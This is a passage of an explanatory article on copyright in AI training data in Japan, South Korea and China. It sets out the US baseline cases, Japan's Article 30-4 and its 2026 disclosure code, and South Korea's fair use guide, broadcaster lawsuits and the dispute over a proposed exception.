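# AI training data, authorship and AI law in Japan, China and South Korea, and where frontier models are trained

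## Why the place where a model is trained matters in copyright law

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video on request. Developers build them by copying enormous collections of other people's work, much of it under copyright. Japan, China and South Korea have different rules on that copying, on the ownership of what the model produces, and on the developer's duties. The differences matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Training one takes a very large amount of computing in a data centre, which can be in any of these countries or elsewhere. If one country lets a developer copy books without permission and its neighbour does not, the developer has a reason to copy them in the lenient country.

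It is harder to say whether that reason has influenced anyone. That depends first on what copyright law applies to, which is mostly acts of copying. Developing a model involves many such acts, often in several places.

### Where a developer makes copies

The U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights and advises Congress, published the fullest official account of the process in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The report's legal analysis covers American law, but the engineering it describes is the same everywhere. The steps are easier to understand with a single novel as an example.

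The novel enters the training data when a developer downloads it. The file may come from a publisher that sold a licence, a web page visited by an automated crawler, or a pirate library. Common Crawl, which runs a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, told the Office that it contributed to 82% of the raw text used to train GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020. The Pile, a dataset used to train several language models, included Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers often describe such material as "publicly available", which may mean only that somebody put it on the internet.

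Developers next clean the data by filtering out junk, converting formats, and removing page elements such as "next" buttons, and sometimes the author's name and copyright notice. They then merge several collections into one. Each of these steps can create another copy of the novel, and deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. The finished dataset may also contain the novel more than once, because developers deliberately repeat the sources they value. The Office concluded that these steps clearly involve the reproduction right, which is the copyright holder's right to control copying, and most commenters on its study agreed or did not dispute this.

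For the main training run, called pre-training, engineers copy the dataset again, onto fast storage beside the chips. The system takes in the text in batches, predicts each next word, and adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers) to bring its predictions closer to the real text. Each batch sits in memory only briefly, and American courts have disagreed about how long data must stay in memory to count as a copy. One court found a copy where software stayed in memory long enough for a technician to read an error log, while another found none where a video stream passed through a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds. The disagreement may not matter much here, because there are permanent copies on either side of this step.

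Whether the weights themselves contain the novel matters a great deal. Google told the Office that a model holds no copy of its training data. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, made the same argument about the image model Stable Diffusion. The model fits in 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of the image collection behind it takes up about 80,000, which the group said was too much for any compression to fit into the model. Other results suggest that a model can contain some of its training text. When researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the opening of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", it gave "green" a 20% probability after "Colorless" and every later word a probability above 90%, so the model in effect contains the sentence as a series of near-certain predictions.

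These two findings are compatible because a model cannot retain everything it trained on but does retain some of it. Researchers found that an older model, GPT-J 6B, had memorised at least 1% of the Pile, a training dataset of over 200 million documents. The Office compared memorised text to a JPEG file, which stores a photograph as a list of numbers but is still a copy. In its view, copying a model's weights infringes only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work. People who did not train a model can also face legal risk. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a California court let a claim proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used a finished model.

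Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, to make the model follow instructions or specialise in a subject. It can involve copying new works, and a different company may do it. After Meta released Llama 3, Nvidia and the search company Perplexity trained their own models on top of it. A model may therefore have been trained in two or three places.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights on servers they control and let customers send in requests. Some other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. One version of Llama 3 was downloaded over 6 million times in a single month before the Office's study came out. If the weights contain passages of the novel, each download makes another copy of those passages in the country it is downloaded to.

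The last copy is the output, the text or image that the model produces for a user. Users have obtained near-exact film stills, recognisable characters and long stretches of newspaper articles, and the Office thought such outputs likely infringe. This copy is made when somebody uses the model, perhaps years after training and in another country.

Retrieval is separate from training, though people often confuse the two. When a chatbot answers a question about last night's election, the system around the model searches for the result, copies the articles it finds, and gives the model their text along with the question. In a variant, the developer stores documents in a database ahead of time, and the system draws on them when a question arrives. Retrieval makes copies too, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and continues every day while the product is live. Its output also often competes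 directly with the article it came from, which is why news publishers worry about it. A rule that excuses copying for training does not necessarily excuse copying for retrieval, and the Office took the view that each use needs its own analysis.

### One book on four servers

Copying a work is lawful if the copyright holder permits it or the law makes an exception, and these exceptions differ between countries. Some countries have a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without asking permission. The European Union has one that covers commercial use, but rights holders can opt out by stating, often in machine-readable form, that a work may not be used this way. Other countries have fair use, an open-ended defence that courts apply case by case. In the United States, a judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of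 the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. The defendant has to prove the defence. A developer can largely tell in advance whether a specific exception covers its copying, but it may not know whether fair use does until a court rules.

Suppose a Korean novelist publishes a book in Seoul, and a developer copies it onto servers in Tokyo, Seoul, Beijing and Virginia. All four countries belong to the Berne Convention, the 1886 treaty under which each member protects foreign authors as it protects its own, so the novelist has a reproduction right in each. But these are four national rights, and each covers only copying within that country. Lawyers call this principle territoriality.

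For the Tokyo copy, the developer would rely on Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, which permits copying for purposes other than enjoying what a work expresses. For the Seoul copy, it would have to argue fair use, since Korea has no exception written for AI training. China's statute lists the uses it permits, and training is not among them, so the developer would need a court to excuse the Beijing copy. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated training as permissible so long as the model does not produce infringing outputs, according to *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026), a case map from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The four factors of US fair use would apply to the Virginia copy. The novelist could therefore win in one place and lose in another, even though the file and the purpose are the same each time. The novelist's Korean nationality or residence in Seoul would not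 bring the Tokyo copy under Korean law.

The same map includes an example from outside East Asia, in which the picture agency Getty Images had no copyright claim in London over training outside the United Kingdom.

Developing a model can involve copying in several countries. If an engineer downloads a novel in Virginia, cleans the text there and sends the dataset to Tokyo for training, the Virginia copies remain subject to American law wherever the training takes place. If the finished chatbot later recites a chapter to a reader in Seoul, that output raises a question under Korean law, even if the training was lawful in Japan. Because copyright law is territorial, a developer can choose which country's rules apply to each copy by choosing where to make it, but this does not let the developer choose one country's rules for the whole model.

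### The American baseline

Most of the leading developers are American, so training abroad would mean moving away from US law, which is unsettled. In June 2025, two federal judges in Northern California ruled two days apart. Both found training on books highly transformative, meaning that it served a purpose very different from that of the originals, according to *Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, training was fair use and so was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not, according to the judge's summary in Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025). Anthropic settled, and in July 2026 a judge approved a payment of $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement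 over pirated books* (2026). The payment was for how Anthropic obtained the books, since the ruling had already found the training to be fair use.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, with evident reluctance. The authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence of market dilution, his term for AI-written works flooding the market and reducing sales of human-written ones. He expected that other authors would often win with better evidence. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes him writing that "in many circumstances it will be illegal" to train on protected works without permission.

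The third case went against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, the research service of Thomson Reuters. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, and many of the questions in them came from Westlaw's headnotes, the short editorial summaries above each judgment. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), decided on 29 September, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes are protected and that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and in direct competition with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Its reach is uncertain because, as the court pointed out, ROSS's tool was not generative and only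 returned passages from existing judgments. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court erred on the merger doctrine, which denies protection where an idea can be put in only a few ways.

American developers therefore have two favourable trial rulings on generative models, one of which came with a warning, and an unfavourable appellate ruling that did not concern a generative model. The $1.5 billion settlement also shows that the source of the files is a separate legal question. A company that downloaded pirated books in California would still face that problem wherever it trained its models.

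### What could move

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity across borders so that the more lenient country's rules apply to it. In AI training, a developer might relocate four things, and the effect of moving each is different.

The most direct way for a company to benefit from another country's lenient copyright law is to do its copying there. It rents servers in that country and uses them to download and clean the data and train the model, while its staff stay in their home country. It gets the full legal benefit only if every copy is made there, including early and careless ones.

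Moving the data means assembling a dataset where that is lawful and sending it elsewhere for training, but whoever receives it makes a new copy under local law. For example, the German nonprofit LAION, whose image collections many developers have used, publishes only links and captions, so anyone who wants to train on the images must download them again in their own country.

A developer can also train a model in one country and offer it in another. The legal risk depends on how much of its training data the model has memorised, and on whether the developer distributes the weights or only answers requests from a server abroad.

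A company could move its headquarters or set up a subsidiary in another country. This alone does little to change which copyright law applies, because that depends on where the copying takes place. Neither step helps against market-access rules, which bind a company because people in a country use its service, wherever the model was trained.

Companies have warned for some time that copyright law could drive AI development out of the United States. Qualcomm told the Copyright Office that if American law on training became stricter than other countries' law, or merely stayed uncertain, there would be "unavoidable incentives" to take AI development abroad. The venture capital firm a16z predicted that copyright liability would very likely make the United States lose its lead in AI. Both were arguing for a looser rule, so their forecasts are weak evidence that anyone will leave. But uncertainty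 does create an incentive to move, as strictness does, so a country with a clear exception is attractive even if an American court might eventually have reached the same result.

The positions in the three countries as of December 2026 are, in outline:

| | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying for training | Article 30-4 permits it for non-enjoyment purposes, unless it unreasonably harms the copyright holder | No dedicated exception; developers rely on fair use, and a proposed new exception is in dispute | No express exception in the statute; courts decide case by case |
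| Copyright in outputs | Only where a person made a creative contribution, meaning human choices that shaped the result | Only for the human contribution | Courts have protected some AI-assisted images where the user's choices were creative enough |
| AI statute | AI Promotion Act (2025), mostly about policy and cooperation, with no fines | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, with binding duties for some developers and services | No single AI statute; binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023 |

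## Japan's copyright exception for AI training

In 2009 the Diet, Japan's parliament, added Article 47-7 to the Copyright Act, allowing people to copy and adapt works by computer to analyse the information in them. The law professor Tatsuhiro Ueno, in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, describes it as the first text and data mining exception in the world. The United Kingdom followed in 2014, the European Union in 2019 and Singapore in 2021. The article's one exclusion was for databases compiled for data analysts. Analysts are the only customers for such databases, so free copying would leave the sellers with no market.

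In 2018 the Diet replaced this with a wider provision, Article 30-4, which took effect on 1 January 2019, according to The National Law Review's *Japan’s New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024). It also covers passing copies to other people, sending them over a network, and analysis done without a computer. The lawyer Kei Teshirogi explains in *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works* (2024) that copyright protects the economic value a work has because people enjoy the ideas or emotions in it. A program that counts which words follow which in a novel does not take away any of its readers. For this reason, a government council had classed such uses as not normally harmful to rights holders. In May 2018 a committee of the Diet's upper house resolved that whatever the old article allowed should stay allowed.

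### Article 30-4, test by test

Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work in any way, to the extent considered necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let someone else enjoy them. A proviso excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work or the circumstances of the use. In court, the developer raises the exception as a defence, and the rights holder can invoke the proviso in response.

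The exception depends mostly on the purpose of the use, which must not be to enjoy the work, as people do when they read a novel or watch a film. The statute gives data analysis as an example of a use without that purpose, and defines it as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing the language, sounds or images in a large number of works. The official interpretation counts training a generative model as data analysis, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025). A company can rely on the exception even if it intends to sell the model. The same purpose test applies to pre-training, fine-tuning, retrieval, evaluation and safety testing, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), whose Japan chapter comes from the law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama.

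The necessary-extent test has caused much less argument. The words "in any way" allow a developer to annotate works as well as copy them, and to give a finished dataset to another company. LAION shares only links to images, but a Japanese supplier could share the images themselves as long as the purpose remained analysis. On a plain reading, the necessity limit allows a developer to copy whole novels, because language models train on whole texts, but not to put them on a public web page, since no analysis needs that.

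Scholars dispute the scope of the proviso against unreasonable prejudice. For copying that was lawful before 2018, Ueno thinks the proviso should still exclude little more than databases made for analysts, because the Diet meant to widen the exception. Others think its broad wording should exclude more.

Unlike European law, Article 30-4 does not let rights holders, including foreign authors, opt out of training, even when it is commercial. It also does not require the developer to have had lawful access to the work, as European law does.

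### The General Understanding of March 2024

The Diet wrote Article 30-4 before the first popular chatbots appeared, and by 2023 creators and developers disagreed about how it applied to them. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, decided not to wait for precedents to accumulate. An expert subcommittee, which included Ueno, met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024 and received 24,938 public comments. On 15 March 2024 it published the "General Understanding on AI and Copyright", which also covers copyright in AI outputs. The document does not bind the courts, but lawyers treat it as the main guide because there are so few judgments.

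Its most important point is that Article 30-4 does not apply if a developer copies works both for analysis and so that somebody can enjoy them. The subcommittee's example is copying works to train an existing model further so that it outputs all or part of their original expression. Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can also fall outside the article if the facts show that the purpose was to produce outputs in which people can directly perceive a work's creative expression.

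Some scholars reject this approach because the statute lists data analysis as an example of non-enjoyment, so in their view analysis can never involve enjoyment. Ueno defends the subcommittee by citing Article 47-5, which permits minor uses of a work alongside the results of a search or computer analysis, such as the snippet under a search result. On his reading, copying meant to show people the original falls under that narrower article.

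Since a developer's purpose is hard to prove, the subcommittee also considered a model's outputs as evidence of it. If a model sometimes produces passages from its training data, that does not ordinarily show that the developer had an enjoyment purpose. If it does so "remarkably frequently", that may be one factor in inferring that purpose. The word "remarkably" is there because Ueno objected that, without it, companies might think they would lose the exception unless they prevented frequent overlaps.

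The subcommittee disagreed most about style. Suppose a company trains a model only on Akira Toriyama's manga and then floods the market with drawings that look like his but copy none of them. Most members thought the proviso would not apply, because copyright does not protect style. "A certain number" thought it could, because the artist would still lose customers. Ueno agrees with the majority, arguing that the loss does not harm any interest that copyright protects and that the minority's reasoning would endanger reverse engineering of software, which everyone agrees Article 30-4 allows.

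This is close to Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory, so the majority view in Japan is most favorable to developers on the question where American law is least favorable to them.

The proviso clearly applies to databases organised and sold for analysis, as the old carve-out did. The subcommittee extended this to publishers that put articles on a website and also sell organised access to them through an API, a connection that software uses to fetch data. A developer who scrapes the articles from the public pages to avoid the fee may in effect be copying the database, and may lose the exception.

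Ueno stresses that this gives individual writers little. Any claim concerns the database, which must show creativity in how its maker selected or arranged the information, and the scraped collection must resemble it in that respect. The article writers gain no claim of their own. In July 2024 the agency published a checklist advising creators that they could legally prevent training by selling their works as a training dataset. Ueno warned that this could mislead them, because copyright in the individual works would still not prevent training.

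Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. In Japan, the file does not by itself take a work outside Article 30-4, but it can be evidence that the exception does not apply. If a site blocks training crawlers, and its owner's past sales or licences suggest that the owner will offer a database for analysis, a developer who bypasses the block and collects pages in bulk may be harming the future market for that database. The exception would then not cover the copying. This rule does not help a blogger who has no plans to sell data, though the blogger may have a claim for breach of contract if the developer agreed to terms that forbid scraping.

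**Pirated sources.** The exception does not require lawful access to a work, so it may cover a book taken from a pirate site. Anthropic settled claims over such books in the United States. A developer in Japan still takes a risk if it trains on material from a site it knows hosts pirated copies, because a court is then more likely to hold the developer itself responsible if people use the finished model to produce infringing material. Japanese courts do not award punitive or statutory damages, so a successful claimant generally recovers lost profits or a reasonable royalty.

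### Two training runs in Tokyo

If a developer downloads the Seoul novelist's book to servers in Tokyo, along with millions of other texts, to train a general chatbot that it will sell by subscription, Article 30-4 permits the copying. The developer's purpose is statistical analysis, it needs the full text, and the novelist does not sell a database for analysts. The notice on her website forbidding AI training makes no difference.

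The developer then trains the chatbot further on her twelve novels so that subscribers can get her best-known chapters almost word for word on request. This run has an enjoyment purpose alongside the analysis, so Article 30-4 no longer applies. Article 47-5 does not cover it either, because reproducing whole chapters is not a minor use. The developer infringes when it copies the novels for this second run, before any subscriber asks for a chapter.

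She could seek damages and an injunction, and perhaps the removal of her books from the dataset. Courts would not ordinarily order a developer to delete a model, because lawyers do not usually regard a trained model as a copy of the works it was trained on. Courts might order deletion of a model that is very likely to produce infringing material, as this one is by design.

If the developer had wanted only new stories in her style, most of the subcommittee would have found no unreasonable prejudice. The developer would still have to show that it was not trying to reproduce her actual sentences, which is harder when the training set is twelve books by one person.

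### The newspapers against Perplexity

The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association has criticised AI development under Article 30-4 since the spring of 2023, according to AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection*. In 2025 its members began to sue Perplexity, whose service searches the web and writes answers from what it finds. The Yomiuri Shimbun group brought one case, and the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei jointly brought another. The publishers want injunctions and damages from the Tokyo District Court, and allege among other things that Perplexity used articles from behind paywalls and ignored robots.txt. Both suits were pending in September 2026, according to Chambers, which describes them as the first to directly test the article's proviso in this setting.

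The newspapers' lawsuits against Perplexity are mainly about retrieval. When the system fetches an article to answer a question, the developer can argue that the copying is analysis under Article 30-4. If the answer shown to the user includes the newspaper's own expression, that use must qualify under Article 47-5, which requires it to be minor and incidental to the result. Ueno's example of a qualifying use is a plagiarism checker that displays the matching passage. An answer that people read in place of the article is harder to describe as incidental. A ruling against Perplexity on that point would not affect ordinary pre-training, but a broad ruling on the proviso could, because the same wording applies to both.

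The newspapers might also win on grounds other than copyright. In 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court ruled against a service that copied Yomiuri headlines. It held that copyright did not protect the headlines, but that copying them repeatedly, commercially and nearly word for word was a tort, a civil wrong. It awarded damages but refused an injunction.

### The 2026 strategy and disclosure code

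The government has left Article 30-4 unchanged and turned to voluntary rules. Its annual intellectual property strategy, published in June 2026, set up work on a transparency code for generative AI, stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights (Sekiguchi, 2026, *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy*). The Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat (内閣府知的財産戦略推進事務局), which drafted the strategy, named training data among the new problems. It was also worried that Japan uses too little AI. Only 55.2% of Japanese companies reported using generative AI at work, against more than 90% in the United States, Germany and China. That worry makes the government unlikely to narrow the exception soon.

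Japan's Cabinet Office released a draft principle code for generative AI in December 2025 and took comments until 26 January, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Draft Principle Code for Generative AI* (2026). The government adopted the final version on 25 August, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*. The code draws on the spirit of the AI Promotion Act of 2025 and has no legal force.

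Companies that accept the code either follow each principle or publish their reasons for not doing so, an approach known as "comply or explain". Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* contains three principles:

- A company publishes an outline of its models, training data and crawlers, and of what it does to protect intellectual property. The expected measures include respecting paywalls and robots.txt and trying to avoid pirate sites.
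- A rights holder who is in a legal dispute, or preparing for one, can ask whether particular web addresses were in the training data.
- A user whose output resembles an existing work can ask the same about that work, but must promise not to use the answer in litigation.

The government is asking companies to adopt the measures on robots.txt and pirate sites voluntarily, since Article 30-4 does not require them. The inquiries from rights holders may be more useful. Japan has no equivalent of American discovery, in which each side must hand over documents, and most of its procedures for obtaining evidence are available only after a case has begun. An author who suspects that a model was trained on her book therefore has no easy way to find out before she sues.

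The voluntary code also applies to companies without an office in Japan if people there can use their services. An American developer that trains in Virginia and offers its chatbot in Japan is therefore covered. A foreign company that trains in Tokyo and serves only customers abroad appears to be outside the code's scope. The Cabinet Office excluded companies that only do research, contractors that handle one part of development, and systems very unlikely to produce infringing content.

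The disclosures may reveal little, judging by the sample answers in the Cabinet Office's *Summary of disclosure items Specific examples*. The sample answer for web crawling is "Conducted". A company that has licensed another firm's model may decline to name the firm, citing confidentiality. Companies do not have to reveal trade secrets, and the Cabinet Office does not review what they submit. On paper, the code still goes further than European law in one respect, because it asks companies to make all the listed items public, while the EU's AI Act reserves much of the technical documentation for the authorities and other companies.

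Reactions to the rules were divided. In *「生成 AI の適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（修文案）」に関する意見* (2026), the software industry group BSA welcomed the narrower range of companies covered and the absence of forced disclosure. The Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, called the rules gutted in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き/罰則なし 権利保護置き去り* (2026). Amber V's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026) reports that many Japanese internet users doubted the big overseas companies would comply at all.

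The early evidence on that last point is mixed. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the Cabinet Office began taking filings on 26 October 2026 and that five companies filed on the first day, including Google and the Japanese developer SB Intuitions. So at least one overseas giant took part. But Google and another of the five, ABEJA, said they would not answer rights holders' inquiries about individual web addresses. The code allows them to refuse if they explain why, but rights holders then lose the part of the code that is most useful to them.

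### Is Japan a paradise for machine learning?

Ueno has promoted Japan as a "paradise for machine learning" since 2016. The case for the label is strong because Japanese law does not restrict who may train AI or for what purpose, and authors cannot refuse the use of their work. The Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *Copyright infringement by AI products Eligibility of AI products as works* (2025) similarly describes the exception as broad by international comparison and as an encouragement to AI development.

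Other people used the same facts to accuse Japan of "throwing rights-holders under the bus". Stephens (2024), in *Japan’s Text and Data Mining (TDM) Copyright Exception for AI Training*, a post on a copyright blog, disagreed, citing the agency's draft guidance. Creators who argue that the exception has real limits can cite the rule on mixed purposes and the protection of databases. They can also cite the law on outputs, since Ueno himself uses the word "paradise" only for training. An output infringes if it is similar to a protected work and relies on it. If the work was in the training data, courts would ordinarily presume reliance, even if the user had never heard of the work. A company whose model often produces infringing material may be liable along with its users.

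These limits mostly concern what a developer does after pre-training, or whose database it copies. They barely restrict the bulk copying of ordinary web pages and books that a frontier model needs. Chambers finds few publicly known licences for training content in Japan and no established market practice, which is unsurprising because developers can usually copy without a licence. Unlike the newspapers, a novelist whose book is one of millions in a training set usually has no archive to sell and no money to sue.

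## South Korea's fair use rule and the dispute over a new exception

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Intellectual Property 2026* that South Korean law has no text and data mining exception, so developers who copy works there have no equivalent of Japan's Article 30-4. Legislators have submitted several bills to create an exception, but none has become law. Developers' main defence is the fair use clause, Article 35-5 of the Copyright Act. Without a defence, they risk injunctions, damages and criminal penalties.

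The National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, added the fair use clause in 2011 for digital uses that the Copyright Act's specific exceptions did not cover. Stephens, in *Korea's AI Action Plan*, traces the clause to the free trade agreement with the United States and to lobbying by technology companies. The clause permits a use that does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and does not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. This wording follows the "three-step test", which the Berne Convention applies to any exception a member country creates. Courts decide whether a use qualifies by weighing four factors that closely match the American ones.

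Korean courts have applied the clause mostly to ordinary disputes. In September 2025, for example, the Seoul High Court excused a YouTuber who had reused a carmaker's advertisements in videos criticising its cars, according to the court library's law reports (법원도서관, *각급법원(제1,2심) 판결공보*, 2026). The case then went to the Supreme Court. Criticism is one of the oldest grounds for fair use, so the ruling is little help in judging whether copying millions of books for statistical analysis is fair use.

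### The guide of February 2026

On 26 February 2026 the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, which is responsible for copyright, published a guide to fair use in AI training together with the Korea Copyright Commission, a public body. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026) summarised how it applies each factor:

- **Purpose and character.** A purpose that matches the original's counts against the developer, and so does a commercial aim, but neither settles the matter. Web crawling does not rule out fair use either. Pirated copies, unlawful access and broken copy protection can all weigh against the developer.
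- **Type of work.** Novels, films, art and music, which people enjoy for their own sake, get more protection than factual works. Unpublished works get more than published ones.
- **Amount used.** Copying a whole work usually counts against the developer, but may count in its favour if the purpose requires the whole.
- **Effect on the market.** The question is whether the use replaces demand for the work, either in an existing market or in one that is reasonably likely to develop. Lost chances to sell a licence count.

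The guide also contains hypothetical cases, which Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'* describes:

| Use | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company crawls whole news articles without permission to run a summary service | No | Readers no longer visit the publisher, which loses subscriptions and advertising |
| An education company buys hundreds of digital textbooks, trains on them and compiles new ones | No | The new books compete with the old |
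| A company copies photos from paid image sites without permission, trains on them and sells the generated images | No | The images compete with the photos |
| A company buys thousands of music tracks, trains on them and sells a voice-conversion service | No | The service harms the music market |
| A state-funded institute trains a language model on public data to study inequality | Yes | The use is non-profit and has a new purpose |
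| A developer trains a model on open-access papers to summarise research | Yes | The model extracts ideas and data, not expression |
| A company analyses films it has bought to find patterns in how criminals move | Yes | The films are only objects of analysis |

The textbook and music examples are the least favourable to developers, because the company paid for every copy and still loses on fair use. Most of the Japanese subcommittee would probably have allowed the textbook project, as long as the new books did not reproduce the old ones' wording. The Korean ministry's concern with lost sales is closer to Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory.

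None of these examples involves a company training a general-purpose chatbot on the open web, which is the case that matters for frontier models. Suppose a developer copies the Seoul novelist's book in Seoul, along with millions of other texts, to train a chatbot that it sells by subscription. The chatbot's different purpose helps the developer's fair use defence, but its commercial aim does not. Novels are among the most protected works. The developer copied the whole book, but can argue that training requires whole texts. The result may depend on whether AI-written fiction takes the novelist's readers and whether she could have sold a licence. A court could reasonably decide either way. If the developer copied the book in Tokyo instead, the novelist would have almost no claim.

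Accounts differ on how the guide treats improperly obtained data. Shin & Kim describe unlawful access as one consideration under the first factor. Asia Business Daily's *AI Trained on Millions of Books Avoids Liability* reports that the ministry excludes such data from fair use altogether, including data collected by ignoring a site's robots.txt file. Either way, the ministry is stricter than Japan, where a pirated source does not by itself remove the exception. But the guide's examples are not official interpretations of the Act, and the courts can depart from them.

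### The broadcasters' lawsuits

South Korea's three main television broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, have brought the cases most likely to test the clause. In January 2025 they sued Naver, which runs the country's leading search portal, alleging that it used their news without permission to train its language models HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X (OECD, *Korean Broadcasters Sue Naver Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on News Content*, 2025). They also accuse it of unfair business practices. At a hearing on 8 September 2026, Naver argued that its content-sharing contracts with the broadcasters covered the use and that the use was fair in any case (Yoo, *Naver maintains contracts shield it from broadcasters' AI copyright claims*, 2026). The court had not yet ruled.

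The contract defence could make the case less useful as a precedent for developers without similar contracts. Naver has long shown the broadcasters' news on its portal under agreements with them. If the judges find that those agreements also allowed training, they would not have to decide whether training is fair use.

The broadcasters sued OpenAI on 23 February 2026, three days before the guide came out. Asia Business Daily's *Terrestrial Big Three File First Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first attempt by a Korean broadcaster to hold a global AI company legally liable. The broadcasters are asking the Seoul Central District Court for damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement, according to China Daily's *S. Korea's top broadcasters sue OpenAI* (2026).

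OpenAI relies on fair use, but it may have a stronger argument in territoriality. If it copied the broadcasts on servers outside South Korea, the Korean reproduction right does not clearly cover that copying. The broadcasters would have a stronger claim over ChatGPT's answers to users in South Korea, if those answers repeat their reports. Naver, as a Korean company, would find the territorial argument harder to make.

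Rights holders can also use other laws. In April 2025 the Korean Association of Newspapers complained to the Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, that Naver had abused its market dominance by training AI on news. Park and colleagues explain that scraping can also infringe a database producer's rights or breach the unfair competition statute. In December 2025 the Patent Court ordered a company to stop copying property listings from another company's website (특허법원, *2024나11433 손해배상(지)*, 2025). That case did not involve AI training, but a developer that scrapes a Korean website in bulk could face a similar order.

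### Item 32

The government was divided over a new exception before the public dispute began. In September 2025 the ministry for small businesses was preparing a bill on AI use by smaller companies that included an exemption for text and data mining, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease Data Regulations Hindering AI Training*. The culture ministry disagreed. Its advisory council had looked at countries with such an exemption and found it not very effective, partly because disputes continued, according to Asia Business Daily's *Culture Ministry Holds 3rd Plenary Meeting of 'AI·Copyright System Improvement Council'*. On 27 November the ministry said it was unlikely to adopt one and would build on fair use, according to MLex's *South Korea unlikely to adopt TDM exemption for AI developers, ministry says* (2025).

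Less than three weeks later, the National AI Strategy Committee proposed the opposite. The committee, which President Lee Jae Myung chairs, is the country's top AI policy body. In item 32 of its draft AI action plan, published on 15 December, it called for "explicit exceptions under the Copyright Act" for collecting and analysing works found on the web. It wanted the culture ministry to prepare the amendment by mid-2026.

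Baek Eun-ok, the computer scientist who led the government committee's data work, described the proposed exception as a change from "permission first, use later" to "use first, settle later". Korean law had allowed the second approach only for limited purposes, such as teaching materials, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't committee faces backlash after 'use first, settle later' AI data training*. The committee was considering it for works whose owners were hard to identify, or were known but had not opted out.

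On 13 January 2026 sixteen groups of creators and rights holders, including the Korea Music Copyright Association, demanded that the committee withdraw the plan. They accused the state of forcibly taking private property to benefit companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Will Creators Be Sacrificed for AI G3?*. At a meeting two days later, the committee told rights holders and industry groups that the principle would not apply to works with clear owners and an established market, such as news, books, music and video, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*.

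The final plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), came out in February and deals with three kinds of case separately:

- Where a licensing market exists, the government supports deals between owners and developers.
- Where no market exists, the government helps owners mark their works as off limits for training. Developers with lawful access may train on works whose owners have not refused, or whose owners are unclear. In return they have to be open about their data, and the government is to encourage revenue sharing later.
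- For models with a large public benefit, the government makes sure that fair use works as intended. The example is its own project to build independent Korean foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run.

The committee still wrote that an explicit exception in the Copyright Act would ultimately be desirable, but it now instructed the culture ministry to write a reform plan that respects creators who want to be asked first. This would give authors more control than they have in Japan, which has no opt-out.

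International rights holders still objected to the narrower version. On 14 May, 19 organisations, including the Motion Picture Association, the record industry body IFPI and several Korean film associations, asked the committee and a member of the Assembly not to introduce any exception. Their letter, IMPF's *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (2026), urged the government to wait for the Korean court cases. It also noted that Australia had rejected an exception in October 2025 and that the British government had dropped its preferred version in March 2026.

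### Certainty, payment, disclosure and refusal

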